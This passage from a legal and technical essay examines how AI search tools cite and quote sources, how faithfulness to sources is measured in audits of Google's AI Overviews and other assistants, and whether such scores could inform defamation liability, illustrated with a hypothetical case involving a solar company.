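Perplexity also argues, in a copyright case, that the user makes any copy, because the user presses the button and the system does the rest automatically. Law360's *The New York Times Company v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2025) reports the newspapers' reply that Perplexity cannot blame users for the output of a system it built. Perplexity relies on a 2008 decision about customers who chose which television programmes to record. The Northgate user chose only a question and had no control over the answer, so the argument would apply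 poorly to defamation.

Trademark law also does little for most people whom an AI tool might misquote. A dilution claim requires a name that the general public knows, and Perplexity disputes that even The Athletic qualifies, although it has some 12 million subscribers according to the complaint. The customer who wrote Page A has no trademark, so if an answer credited him with saying that the attorney general had sued Northgate, he would have to rely on other claims, such as defamation.

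### How systems quote and attribute

Some misattributions come from how a system produces its citations. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin built and compared several methods in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024).

Their simplest system showed only extracts. It took the text of the top 50 Google results for a question, cut it into snippets of about 1,000 characters, and used a retrieval model to select the ten most relevant. For some groups of questions, the researchers used passages that came with the test data instead.

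A second system wrote answers made up mostly of quotations. The researchers gave the language model GPT-4 the snippets and told it to answer in word-for-word quotes. They ran it ten times for each question and kept the answer with the fewest unquoted words. On average, 82% of the words in these answers were in quotation marks. A simple text search then matched each quote to its snippet. A made-up quotation would have no match, so a provider could use the same check to block it before a user saw it.

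For freer answers, the researchers had GPT-4 rewrite the quoted version and then identify which quotes supported each new sentence. The answer was therefore written from the same quotes that were used as evidence for it.

The last method finds sources after the answer is written. GPT-4 answered from its training alone, and a Google tool then looked for passages that supported each sentence. The researchers also tested Google's Gemini as it worked in August and September 2024. Google had said that the sources Gemini cited were not necessarily the ones it had used to write the response.

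Attaching citations afterwards creates a problem under Section 230. If the model wrote the sentence about the deposit from memory and the system found Page A later, the link shows that someone else has made the same accusation, but not that this person supplied the one in the answer. The provider could still argue that the accusation must have come from some page in the training data, but it might be unable to name the page.

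Citations added after the answer was written were also wrong more often. In the answers that condensed the quotes but stayed closest to their meaning, the researchers found faults in 23 of 998 sampled citations, compared with 34 of 193 when the Google tool added the sources afterwards and 28 of 244 for Gemini. Three quarters of Gemini's faulty citations led to a passage that shared keywords with the sentence but did not support it. Page B shares "solar", "attorney general" and "sued" with the false sentence about Northgate, so a system that matches keywords could easily cite it.

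Only 3 of 1,383 sampled citations had quotation errors, and in all three the system had taken the words out of context. In one, it answered a question about the Indian constitution with the sentence "Right to property is legal right but not a Fundamental Right". The sentence came from a multiple-choice exercise, where it was one of the statements students had to judge. The text search could not have caught this error because the words matched exactly.

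### What quoting costs the user

If quotation is legally safer and easier to check, one may ask why providers don't use it for everything. Worledge and colleagues tested this with 480 questions and 31 paid raters. They defined their types of answer by comparing each sentence, *u*, with the set of quotes cited for it, *Q*:

- A quoted answer consists of the quotes themselves and a few linking words.
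- A paraphrased answer contains the same information as the quotes, so each follows from the other (*Q* ⇔ *u*).
- An entailed answer may leave things out and draw conclusions, but it adds nothing that does not follow from the quotes (*Q* ⇒ *u*).
- An abstractive answer may also contain claims without any cited support.

The fifth type was the plain list of extracts. Raters used a three-point scale to score how useful each answer seemed. They also checked whether the citations supported everything in a sentence, which the researchers call coverage, and a timer recorded how long this check took.

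The freer answers seemed more useful but were harder to verify. The paper reports that perceived usefulness rose by about 200% from the list of extracts to the answers with sources added afterwards. That figure is hard to interpret, because on a scale from one to three it would mean going from the lowest possible score to the highest, so the researchers may have rescaled the ratings. Coverage fell by more than half between the same two formats, to 43.4%, and Gemini's was only 15.0%. Checking a sentence in the freer answers took up to three times as long as in a quoted answer. Paraphrasing the quotes added over 40% to the time, although the information was the same.

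The main weaknesses of quoted answers were their length, at 57 words on average against 33 for entailed answers, and their tendency to stop before the conclusion. When asked whether the directors of two films came from the same country, the quoting system gave four separate facts about the films and their directors, while the entailed answer began with "No". Among the quoted answers to questions of this kind that scored below the top mark, 52.5% gave the premises but not the conclusion. Users seem to want the conclusion, which is the hardest sentence to attribute to a source page.

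The absolute figures are old, since GPT-4 and the Gemini of 2024 are far behind current models. The raters also judged how useful an answer looked without checking whether it was true. Xu and colleagues' much better results for AI Overviews in 2026 suggest that citation has improved a good deal, but the two results are not directly comparable, because a sentence counted as covered in Gemini's score only if its own citation supported every claim in it. Better models may also write more readable answers around quotations, but readers will probably always need longer to check a reworded sentence against its source than to find an exact quotation.

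The raters in the experiment did not check whether a sentence attributed its claim to a source, though under the German standard that attribution may decide whose statement it is. They counted a source as supporting a sentence if they could truthfully put "According to" and the source in front of it. Outputs 3 and 4 in the Northgate example carry the same accusation from Page A, and both would pass this test. Output 4 leaves out the attribution, but the test adds it, and "According to Page A, Northgate did not return a customer's deposit" is true.

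Worledge and colleagues recommend quotation for high-stakes uses where the sources already put the information in a suitable form, such as legal research, and freer writing for brainstorming. A search provider could make a similar distinction within a single answer, letting the model write freely about how solar panels work but requiring a quotation or a named source for any accusation against an identifiable person or company. Few users would lose much, since most questions involve no accusation, but the system would have to recognise accusations reliably.

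## How is faithfulness to sources measured, and how faithful are current systems?

Researchers can measure an answer's faithfulness by comparing it with its source pages, without knowing whether Northgate really kept a deposit. Three audits of Google's AI Overviews in 2026 found that the sources supported anywhere from about half of the claims to nearly nine in ten. Much of that gap seems to come from how the researchers counted.

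### The procedure

Most studies follow the same four steps. In their audit of AI Overviews, Xu and colleagues proceeded as follows.

1. Split the answer. A language model broke each overview into single factual claims. It dropped headings and repetitions, and replaced words like "it" with the names they stood for, so that each claim made sense alone.
2. Find the evidence. The researchers gave the model the full text of the pages the overview cited, along with the passages that Google's links pointed to.
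3. Judge each claim. The model chose one of five labels. A claim was "clear" if a page directly supported it and "vague" if the support was looser. It was "ambiguous" if the sources conflicted, "incorrect" if a page contradicted it, and "omitted" if no page addressed it.
4. Add up the results. "Clear" and "vague" counted as support.

For example, one overview described Artemis II as a crewed mission that orbits the Moon. A cited page said the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit, so the claim counted as incorrect. Another overview said tickets for the Coachella festival were available on AXS. The cited pages named other sellers, so that claim counted as omitted, though it may well have been true.

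### The scores, worked out for Northgate

The simplest score is the share of claims that have support:

faithfulness = supported claims ÷ all claims

This ignores which link stands beside which claim. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, therefore defined two scores for the links themselves:

citation recall = statements fully supported by their own citations ÷ all statements about the outside world

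citation precision = (*F* + *P*) ÷ *N*

Here *N* is the number of citations in the answer, and *F* is the number that fully support their statement. *P* is the number that support only part of their statement, counted only when the statement's citations together support all of it and none does so alone. Suppose an answer says that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, and cites one page for each half. Both citations count, because a system should not lose points for combining pages. A system that cited every page on the internet after every sentence would have high recall but very low precision.

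Output 4, "Northgate did not return a customer's deposit", contains one claim and one link. Output 5, "Yes, Northgate has been sued by the attorney general", contains one claim and two links.

| | Faithfulness | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 4 | 1/1 = 100% | 1/1 = 100% | 1/1 = 100% |
| Output 5 | 0/1 = 0% | 0/1 = 0% | 0/2 = 0% |

Output 4 gets full marks even if the customer lied. Output 5 has a precision of zero because the two pages together do not support the whole sentence, even though Page B arguably supports part of it by reporting that the attorney general sued a solar company.

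In a longer answer, the same falsehood lowers the score only slightly. The overviews that Xu and colleagues examined contained 12.9 claims on average. If the sentence about the attorney general were the only unsupported claim among thirteen, faithfulness would be 12/13, or 92%. The median overview in the audit scored 93.3%, but only 41.9% of the overviews had support for every claim.

### From human judges to software

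Rashkin and colleagues proposed the "According to" test for support before these scores were produced, under the name Attributable to Identified Sources. Worledge and colleagues' raters also used it.

Liu and colleagues applied this test to four products in early 2023: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. They put 1,450 questions to each, and 34 paid annotators judged the answers. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences (recall), and 74.5% of the citations supported their sentence (precision). Recall was 68.7% for Perplexity but only 11.1% for YouChat, mostly because YouChat often gave no citation.

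An annotator needed about four minutes to check each answer with citations, which is too slow for tens of thousands of answers. Two other projects from 2023 helped automate the work. FActScore, by Min and colleagues, split long texts into "atomic" facts and reported the share that a reference source supported, so one wrong detail no longer made a whole sentence fail. ALCE, a benchmark by Gao and colleagues, computed citation recall and precision with a model that predicts whether one text follows from another.

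Current faithfulness checkers are either large general-purpose models prompted to do the task or small models trained for it. According to *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), small checkers such as MiniCheck and HHEM match large ones and cost much less.

### How often do checkers agree with people?

Xu and colleagues had two people label 100 claims that their checker, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, had already judged. The checker matched the agreed human label on 98 of them. The sample contained 20 claims for each label, but about 85% of all claims in the audit were "clear". Weighting the results to correct for this difference gives the checker an accuracy of 95.6%.

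That figure depends heavily on one mistake among the twenty "clear" claims. With so few claims, the true error rate for that label could be close to zero or several times the observed rate. Both of the checker's mistakes favored the overview.

The splitting step lost more. In 100 overviews, the model extracted 1,379 claims, only 24 of them faulty, but missed 273 facts, or about 17% of the total. The checker cannot assess claims that were not extracted, so the audit could miss a false accusation.

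HallOumi, an open checker from the AI company Oumi, did less well in *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), an audit of AI Overviews on health questions. The checker agreed with human coders on 81 of 100 statements. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.61, compared with 0.94 between the two people who labelled claims for Xu and colleagues. In 16 of the 19 disagreements, the human coders found support and HallOumi did not.

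HallOumi seems too strict and the Grok set-up, if anything, too lenient. This difference alone would make the results of the audit that used HallOumi look worse than those of the other.

### A page can support a sentence without having caused it

A model can state from its training alone that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then cite a page that agrees. The page supports the sentence but played no part in producing it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. A model that chooses citations only by matching a word might even cite a page about Berlin's nightlife.

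Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the cited page both supports the statement and influenced it. Most other researchers use "faithfulness" to mean only that the source supports the statement, which is what the scores above measure.

A page can also cause a sentence that it does not support, as Page B very probably did in output 5.

To look for post-rationalization, the researchers tested Command R+, a model that the company Cohere had trained to write answers with citations. They worked in four steps:

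1. They gave the model a question and five retrieved passages, and recorded which passage it cited for each part of the answer.
2. They took a short phrase that had a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different passage, where it had no context.
3. They asked the question again with the altered passage among the sources.
4. They checked whether the model now cited the altered passage for the phrase.

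The old phrase reappeared in 63 to 70% of the new answers, and the researchers counted only those answers. When they had added the phrase to a random passage, the model cited that passage in 12% of cases. The rate was 57% for passages the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for passages it had cited for something else.

The researchers summarise this as a lack of faithfulness in up to 57% of citations, which overstates the result. The 57% is the share of cases in which the model cited a passage because of a planted phrase, not the share of its ordinary citations that had no influence on the answer. The test also covers only one model, from 2024, and assumes, as the researchers acknowledge, that adding a phrase does not change how the model produces its answer. It does show that a model can cite a passage because the words match, even when the passage gives no information about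 them.

A more direct test would be to remove the complaint from Page A and ask about Northgate again. If the sentence about the deposit disappeared, the complaint probably caused it. If the sentence remained, the model could produce it without the complaint, though it might still have used the complaint the first time. Only the provider could run this test properly, since an outsider cannot change what the system retrieves.

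Current AI Overviews show a hint of the same problem. Agnoli and colleagues scored overviews against lists of points that physicians had written for each question. Overviews without citations earned 40.4% of the available points for accuracy and completeness, and those with citations earned 39.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Overviews with better-supported statements did not score higher either. Perhaps the model writes much of its health advice from training and adds the links later. But the researchers also offer other explanations, such as outdated source pages, and their data cannot distinguish between them.

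### Four AI assistants and the news

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, is one of the largest international studies of how AI assistants answer news questions. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and added slant.

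They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Significant accuracy problems affected 20%, and missing context affected 14%. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%. This includes answers that cited a page without the claimed information and answers that gave no source. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity.

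In one answer, Gemini attributed a claim about Elon Musk to Radio France. The words came from a satirical radio segment, and Gemini had altered them. The link led to a British newspaper's video that contained none of the information.

The raters worked for broadcasters that want more control over how AI companies use their content, so they had an interest in the result. They also knew their reporting better than any outside judge would. The figures were still circulating in July 2026, for instance in Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), but they describe much older models. Results were already improving between the BBC's first round of tests and this one, as the share of answers that the BBC rated as having significant issues fell from 51% to 37%.

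### What lies behind the 91%

At the New York Times's request, Oumi tested the accuracy of Google's AI Overviews, and the newspaper published the analysis in April 2026. According to *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the Miami Herald's reprint of the article, Oumi ran 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with known answers. AI Overviews were accurate 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved to its Gemini 3 model.

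An accurate overview did not necessarily have sources to match. Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, gives the details for 1,609 overviews whose cited passages Oumi could find:

- 39% gave the correct answer, and the sources supported every claim.
- 52% gave the correct answer but contained at least one unsupported claim.
- 9% gave a wrong answer.

In 57% of the correct overviews, the cited pages failed to support at least one claim. The unsupported claim may have been something other than the answer, because Oumi judged correctness only for the question asked but checked support for every claim. An overview with the right date and one unsupported aside would count toward the 57%. Of the individual claims, 67% were supported.

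The newspaper also reported that correct answers became harder to verify, with 37% lacking full support in October and 56% in February. According to Webb, these are shares of all answers to the 158 questions Oumi could compare between the two dates. Among correct answers alone, the shares work out to about 42% and 60%. This is still an increase, but the sample is small.

Individual cases show why correctness and support need separate scores. Asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, Google answered 1987, but the museum opened in 1986. One of the three linked pages, from Wikipedia, gave both years, so a checker could have found support for the wrong answer. In another case, Google said there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, even though it linked to the Hall's website, which lists him.

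A Google spokesperson told the newspaper that the study had "serious holes", because SimpleQA contains errors and does not reflect what people search for. Webb replies that Google made a corrected version of SimpleQA, and Gemini models' scores on it are within about three percentage points of their scores on the original. That answers the first objection fairly well but not the second. Oumi also sells tools for building models like its checker, HallOumi++. It tested the checker by hand on only a small sample, such as 25 correct overviews.

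### Why do three audits of the same product disagree?

Agnoli and colleagues collected their overviews in September 2026, using questions from HealthBench. OpenAI published this set of realistic health conversations along with the physicians' criteria. The table compares their audit with the other two.

| | Xu and colleagues | Webb | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Trending searches, half of them about sport | Difficult factual questions | Health questions, typically about 30 words long |
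| Date of searches | March and April 2026 | Early 2026 | September 2026 |
| Claims or statements judged | 98,020 | 4,876 | 12,175 |
| Evidence for each one | Full text of all pages the overview cited | The passages that Google's links pointed to | The pages cited for that statement |
| Checker | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | HallOumi++ | HallOumi |
| Share with support | 89.0% | 67% | 47.1%, or 56.7% after correction |

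The correction in the last column allows for HallOumi's strictness. It is rough, with a plausible range from 45% to 69%.

The gap is especially puzzling for health, where Xu and colleagues found their highest support, 94.8%, although they had only 74 health overviews. Harder questions probably explain part of the gap, but perhaps not much, because support within the later audit fell only from 52.2% for the simplest questions to 46.3% for the most complex.

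The choice of evidence seems more important. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page cited anywhere in the overview, whereas Agnoli and colleagues looked at the pages attached to the statement. If Google cites a supporting page but attaches it to a different sentence, only Agnoli and colleagues would count an error. Oumi's method is stricter in another way, because a claim fails if its support appears elsewhere on the linked page.

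Measured faithfulness also depends on how finely an overview is split into statements. Agnoli and colleagues got about seven statements from an average overview of 283 words, so many statements must have contained several facts, and one poorly supported detail could make a whole statement fail. Xu and colleagues split as finely as they could and got about thirteen claims per overview.

The 56.7% figure excludes factual statements with no citation, which made up 20.8% of all statements. Counting these as unsupported, as Liu and colleagues' citation recall would, lowers the share to about 40%. Xu and colleagues' figure of 11.0% for unsupported claims may be too high, because they could not read Facebook, YouTube and similar sites, which many overviews cite. If those pages supported every doubtful claim they might have supported, the figure would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also counted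 against Google because the cited pages had changed by the time the researchers saved them.

These numbers measure different things, so no single one is the faithfulness rate of AI Overviews. The lower results measure how often the linked page supports the sentence beside it, while the higher ones measure how often the claim appears somewhere in the cited material.

None of the three audits focuses on claims about firms. Another audit, by the company Empirank, comes closer. According to Rijo (2026), in *1 in 9 businesses OpenAI recommended carried a wrong claim, audit finds*, it checked claims about 182 businesses in the output of OpenAI's system, found 24 that were incorrect and could not confirm another 479. But it tested whether the claims were true, not whether they matched the sources, and businesses that an AI tool recommends are unlikely to be the ones accused of fraud in its answers.

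### Where checkers fail

Checkers can confuse subjects with similar names, because a passage often identifies its subject only once. A checker that receives only a paragraph of Page B about "the company" cannot rule out that the paragraph is about Northgate. The splitting step can cause the same mistake if it replaces "the company" with the wrong name. Of the 24 faulty claims that Xu and colleagues found in their sample, half did not make sense alone, for example because a reference remained unclear.

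Searching the page for "Northgate" would catch this error but not every similar one. Jeffery Battle, the businessman who sued Microsoft, has nearly the same name as a convicted man, so a loose search for the businessman's name would also match a page about the convict. Published agreement figures average over all kinds of claims, so a checker could match human judgments 95% of the time and still confuse most people with similar names.

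Missing context is harder to detect because the usual scores cover only what the answer contains. If an answer reports that prosecutors charged a man with fraud but leaves out his acquittal, its sources can support every claim and it scores 100% for faithfulness. The EBU and BBC avoided this problem by having journalists rate context separately. Agnoli and colleagues could measure omissions because physicians had listed in advance what a good answer should contain. Missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points that the overviews lost, and false statements for 11%. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) likewise describes chatbots that got their facts right but failed on context and judgement.

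A source's context can also go missing. A checker that compared Gemini's answer about Musk with the radio transcript would have found most of the quoted words there, but it would also have had to detect that the segment was a joke.

Other claims rest on several pages at once. The sentence about Helen Ward's company, for example, follows from Page A and the company register together, so a checker that processes one page at a time will reject it. A checker given all the pages at once avoids that error, but it may confuse Northgate's complaint with Northfield's lawsuit, as the model did.

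Researchers do not agree on what counts as a single claim, and the choice affects the score. Liu and colleagues used whole sentences because they knew of no clear linguistic definition of a claim. With Page A and Page B as its sources, the sentence "Northgate, which the attorney general sued in 2024, kept a customer's deposit" scores 0% as a single claim. It scores 50% if the lawsuit and the deposit are separate claims, and 33% if the year is a third. If the split also produces "Northgate has customers" and "Northgate takes deposits", which Page A supports, the score rises to 60%.

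## Could a faithfulness score mark the legal line?

Judges compared reports with their sources long before there was software to do it, and one American defence, the fair report privilege, depends on that comparison. It lets a newspaper repeat a false accusation from an official proceeding, or from a public meeting on a matter of public concern. Under section 611 of the Restatement, as quoted by the Free Speech Center, the report must be "accurate and complete or a fair abridgement" of what happened.

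In *O'Donnell v. Field Enterprises*, an Illinois court explained that an incomplete news report keeps the privilege only if it is a fair abridgement. A faithfulness score does not test whether an abridgement is fair, because it ignores omissions.

Additions can also defeat the privilege. A newspaper in Crookston, Minnesota, reported accusations made at a city council meeting against a police officer named Moreno. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Fair report privilege defeated if allegations investigated*, three paragraphs covered the accusations and six followed up on them. The state's supreme court held in *Moreno v. Crookston Times Printing Co* that even an accurate report can lose the privilege if the newspaper adds outside material that conveys a defamatory impression or comments on someone's honesty.

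### When changed words change the meaning

In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court considered altered quotations. Janet Malcolm recorded more than 40 hours of interviews with Jeffrey Masson, a psychoanalyst, for a profile in the New Yorker. The profile quoted him as saying that two senior colleagues saw him as "like an intellectual gigolo". On the tape, he had said they felt he was "a private asset but a public liability".

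Masson argued that any change beyond grammar and syntax made a quotation false. The court disagreed and held that even a deliberate change counts as a knowing falsehood only if it materially changes the meaning. Five of the six disputed passages might have changed the meaning that much. In the sixth, Malcolm quoted Masson as saying he took a new middle name because "it sounded better", but on the tape he said he "just liked it". The court thought that difference immaterial. At a later trial, according to the Free Speech Center's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, a jury found some of the statements false and one defamatory, but did not find that Malcolm had been reckless.

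The court based its test on the older rule of substantial truth. Small inaccuracies do not make a charge false if "the substance, the gist, the sting" of it is true. A statement counts as false only if it would affect the reader's mind differently from the truth.

Comparing the article with the tapes could show whether Malcolm's quotations were true, because they were claims about what Masson had said. The sentence "Northgate did not return a customer's deposit" is a claim about Northgate, so comparing it with Page A shows only whether it matches what the customer wrote.

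LG München I encountered this difference when it compared the AI Overviews with their sources. No linked page connected the publishers with the dubious firms. Customer reviews gave weak support to the claim about subscription traps, since reviewers complained about service and order handling but did not say they had unknowingly subscribed. The claim that the publisher failed to unlock paid digital content may well have matched some reviews. A faithfulness checker would rank these claims from unsupported to supported, but the court prohibited all of them because even a matching review did not prove a claim true.

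### The case for a score

The best argument for using a faithfulness measure is that it detects claims no source makes. Those claims are the most likely to count as the provider's own under the German mix-up rulings, Section 230 and the repetition rule.

Comparing an answer with its source pages can reveal a mix-up that users cannot see on the screen, and it requires no investigation of the facts. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) puts this in terms of sets. Let *K* be the claims in an answer, *E* everything that the permitted evidence supports, and *T* the true facts. An answer is grounded if

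*K* ⊆ *E*

meaning that every claim in the answer is among those the evidence supports. *T* does not appear in the condition. If *K* is finite and one can always determine whether a claim belongs to *E*, one can check an answer without knowing what is true. The false sentence about the attorney general is in *K* but not in *E*, so the check catches it even if nobody asks the attorney general's office. In practice, a checker only estimates whether a claim belongs to *E*, and it sometimes gets this wrong.

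### Five mismatches

An answer that accurately repeats a false source gets a perfect faithfulness score. Suppose a court clerk enters a judgment against another company under Northgate's name. An AI answer that accurately repeats the record would score 100%, and so would one that accurately repeats the customer's lie about the deposit. The fair report privilege would probably protect only the answer based on the court record. According to the Media Law Resource Center (2012), the privilege extends to a reasonably accurate and fair account of an official document even if the document contains errors. An anonymous review is not an official document, so the two answers could have different legal results despite their equal scores.

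A claim can also be true without support from the sources, and truth is a defence to libel. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports that, in its tests, better models were less faithful to documents that assert false or harmful claims. The paper traces this to post-training, the later stage of training in which developers make a model more helpful and safe. If a model silently corrected the customer's lie, Northgate would benefit, but the answer would score lower for faithfulness.

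The second mismatch occurs when true sentences together imply something false. Suppose a user asks whether anyone has sued Northgate, and the tool replies, "Northgate Solar takes deposits from customers. The attorney general has sued a solar company." The two pages support both sentences, so the score is 2/2. But most readers would conclude that the attorney general has sued Northgate. Under the rule that LG München I applied, a court can act against an implied factual claim if readers cannot avoid inferring it. The implied claim about Northgate seems to meet that test, given the user's question. The U.S. Supreme Court also observed in *Masson* that an exact quotation can distort a speaker's meaning when taken out of context.

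Third, a long and mostly accurate answer can contain one grave error. If an answer makes 50 claims and the only unsupported one is that the attorney general sued Northgate, it scores 98%. An answer with 50 claims, five of them wrong but harmless, scores 90%, yet Northgate would sue over the first answer. In *Masson*, the Supreme Court quoted a California court's statement that "the test of libel is not quantitative" and that one sentence in a much longer text can be enough for a libel claim.

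In a 1983 Georgia case, a telephone company got only one letter wrong in a car repair shop's slogan, printing "Get it in gear" as "Get it in rear". Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, cites the case as an example of libel liability for a printing error. A checker could give serious claims more weight, but someone would first have to decide which claims are serious, and that is a large part of what a libel court does.

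Readers also form an impression of the answer as a whole, while a checker scores it claim by claim. Suppose an answer has the heading "Northgate Solar: attorney general lawsuit", followed by an accurate sentence about the suit against Northfield. A checker that drops headings, as the one in Xu and colleagues' audit did, would give the answer a perfect score, but a hurried reader may remember only the heading.

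The same mismatch can also produce a low score for an answer that does no additional harm. If the review says that Northgate kept $2,400 in June and the answer says $2,500 in May, the review supports only one of the answer's three claims, that Northgate kept a deposit, so the score is 33%. If Northgate did keep the money, the wrong amount and month would hardly matter under the substantial truth rule. Quinn Emanuel's *Client Alert* (2026) calls the output in the Walters case "indisputably false", but even such an output need not lead to liability.

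Finally, a provider can present a faithful answer as its own view. Suppose the customer's review ends with "Avoid this company", and the tool tells the user, "Avoid this company." The words match exactly, but the user receives them as the tool's advice. Attribution can be a legal requirement. The Digital Media Law Project's *Fair Report Privilege* explains that, under this privilege, the writer must make clear that the official document or statement was the source. An ordinary faithfulness score would be the same with or without the attribution.

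### How often would a checker be right?

Even a system that rarely adds an unsupported claim will produce many answers that contain one. Suppose an answer has ten claims and each has a 98% chance of being supported, independently of the others. The chance that all ten are supported is

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

so about 18% of answers contain at least one unsupported claim. With thirteen claims, about the average for AI Overviews, the share is 23%.

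Real errors are unlikely to be independent. Xu and colleagues found support for 89% of the claims they audited. If every overview had thirteen claims and errors were independent, about 22% of overviews would have support for every claim, but the researchers found 41.9%. Unsupported claims probably cluster in certain overviews, though differences in overview length must explain some of the gap.

Professional tools have had high error rates too. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites an earlier evaluation in which commercial legal research tools that retrieve sources before answering hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. Some of their makers had advertised them as free of hallucinations. Those tools are no longer current, and the figures do not give an error rate per claim. But even when few claims are wrong, a large share of answers can contain an error, because each answer can make many claims.

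A checker also makes mistakes of its own. Suppose that 2% of claims are unsupported, and that the checker flags 90% of these but also wrongly flags 5% of the supported claims. These rates are invented for illustration. Among 10,000 claims, the result would be:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Supported claims | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| All claims | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

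Only 180 of the 670 flags (about 27%) are correct. The checker is fairly good, but supported claims are so common that a small error rate among them produces most of the flags.

If the provider withheld every ten-claim answer that contained a flag, it would withhold about half of its answers, again assuming independence. About 2% of the answers it showed would still contain an unsupported claim.

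Users lose much less if the provider acts only on flagged accusations against identifiable people and companies. If one claim in a hundred is an accusation, the checker would flag about seven accusations in 10,000 claims, and about two of those flags would be right. The provider could remove all seven with little loss to users, or name the source of any that have one. But it would first need a reliable way to recognise accusations.

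The checker may be less accurate than its average when companies have similar names, so it could miss far more than 10% of the mix-ups that matter most in libel. *VERITYGATE* (2026), which presents a framework for checking explanations that language models write from structured data, reports further weaknesses in using one language model to judge another's text. Its model judge chose the text in the same position in 83% of calls and tended to prefer fluent text that the evidence did not support. But that judge could not see the evidence, so the result is weaker evidence about a checker that receives the source pages.

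### A minimum score

A legislature could set a threshold, for instance by treating an answer as other people's information if its sources support at least 95% of its claims. A provider could then meet the threshold by padding the answer. An answer with one false accusation and one accurate fact scores 50%. If the system adds eighteen accurate facts about solar panels, the score rises to 95%, but the accusation harms Northgate just as much.

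The provider and the claimant would also argue about the method, since the three audits of AI Overviews reached such different results.

In *Masson*, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a similar mechanical line. Masson wanted to let writers alter quotations only to correct grammar. The Court saw no way to distinguish such corrections from other changes except by the meaning they convey to a reasonable reader. It also declined to create a special test of falsity for quotations, because the ordinary principles of libel were sufficient.

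A court can compare the disputed sentence with the source pages instead of relying on an average score. If they don't match, that is strong evidence that the statement is the provider's own. A match is much less conclusive, because courts disagree about who is responsible when an AI answer rewords a source.

### A safe harbour for careful providers

Henderson and colleagues think it makes no sense to look for a state of mind behind AI text, so they propose judging the system's design instead. A provider would be liable for a false statement only if it had not used standard practices meant to prevent such statements. These might include human feedback during training, a procedure for handling persistent errors once someone reports them, and answering questions on sensitive subjects with text taken directly from sources.

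They also describe techniques that compare a summary with its source to check that it adds nothing, but they do not propose a minimum faithfulness score. A provider could qualify for such a safe harbour by running a suitable check, without having to reach a particular score. The drawback is that people harmed by the remaining errors would have no claim, even if the provider's own system had invented the accusation.

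Henderson and colleagues warn that badly designed liability rules could lead companies to tune their models to say only positive things about people. A faithfulness check would discourage some of this, because unsupported praise would also fail. But a system could still pass by retrieving only flattering pages.

Dickinson opposes new rules written for AI. In his view, existing defamation law already covers a provider whose defective design led to the libel, and a provider that keeps publishing a statement after learning it is false and having a chance to correct it. He fears that detailed rules lock in early technology and that the largest companies end up shaping them. He cites, for example, early elevator regulation, when many states barred anyone under eighteen from operating an elevator that travelled faster than 200 feet per minute. A faithfulness threshold could become outdated just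 as quickly, because both the models and the methods of scoring them keep changing. His objection applies less to a general duty to use suitable checks.

European guidance on AI transparency also stops short of treating providers as authors, according to the law firm Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026). The firm reads the EU's non-binding Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content as favouring documentation and risk management, an approach it calls managed responsibility.

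### Evidence of care or carelessness

Courts could consider faithfulness checks as evidence without any new law. Volokh suggests in *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* (The Volokh Conspiracy) that a company might be negligent if it fails to check that the quotations its program produces exist in the training data. The provider of an AI search tool would naturally check the source pages instead, and Worledge and colleagues' text search shows that such a check can be simple.

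The fact that competitors run no such check might not be a defense for a provider. Dickinson cites The T.J. Hooper, a 1932 case about tugboats without working radios, in which Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting available devices. The standard practices in Henderson and colleagues' proposal would therefore have to be good ones, or an industry could protect itself by doing little.

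An overall score is weak evidence in an individual case. A provider with a 98% faithfulness score may have ignored a known problem with company names, while one with 90% may have tried hard to fix it. Volokh acknowledges that companies may fear that juries will find even the best possible design unreasonable because it still allowed some libels. A good score could help a provider's expert explain why some risk remains.

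The checker's record for the disputed sentence would be more useful, though less so for proving actual malice. If the checker flagged the sentence about the attorney general and the system displayed it anyway, a public figure might argue that the provider knew the statement was probably false. But if only 27% of flags are right, a flag alone does not show that the sentence probably lacks support, let alone that it is false. The claimant would also have to show that someone at the company knew of the flag.

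A rule that treated every ignored flag as proof of recklessness would give providers a reason not to run checks. Henderson and colleagues raise a similar concern that state-of-mind requirements may encourage developers not to look into what their models produce. A court could reduce this risk by also holding the lack of a reasonable check against a provider.

### A check after a complaint

The same checker is more useful on sentences that someone has complained about, because those are more likely to be wrong. The table uses the earlier error rates and changes only the share of unsupported claims.

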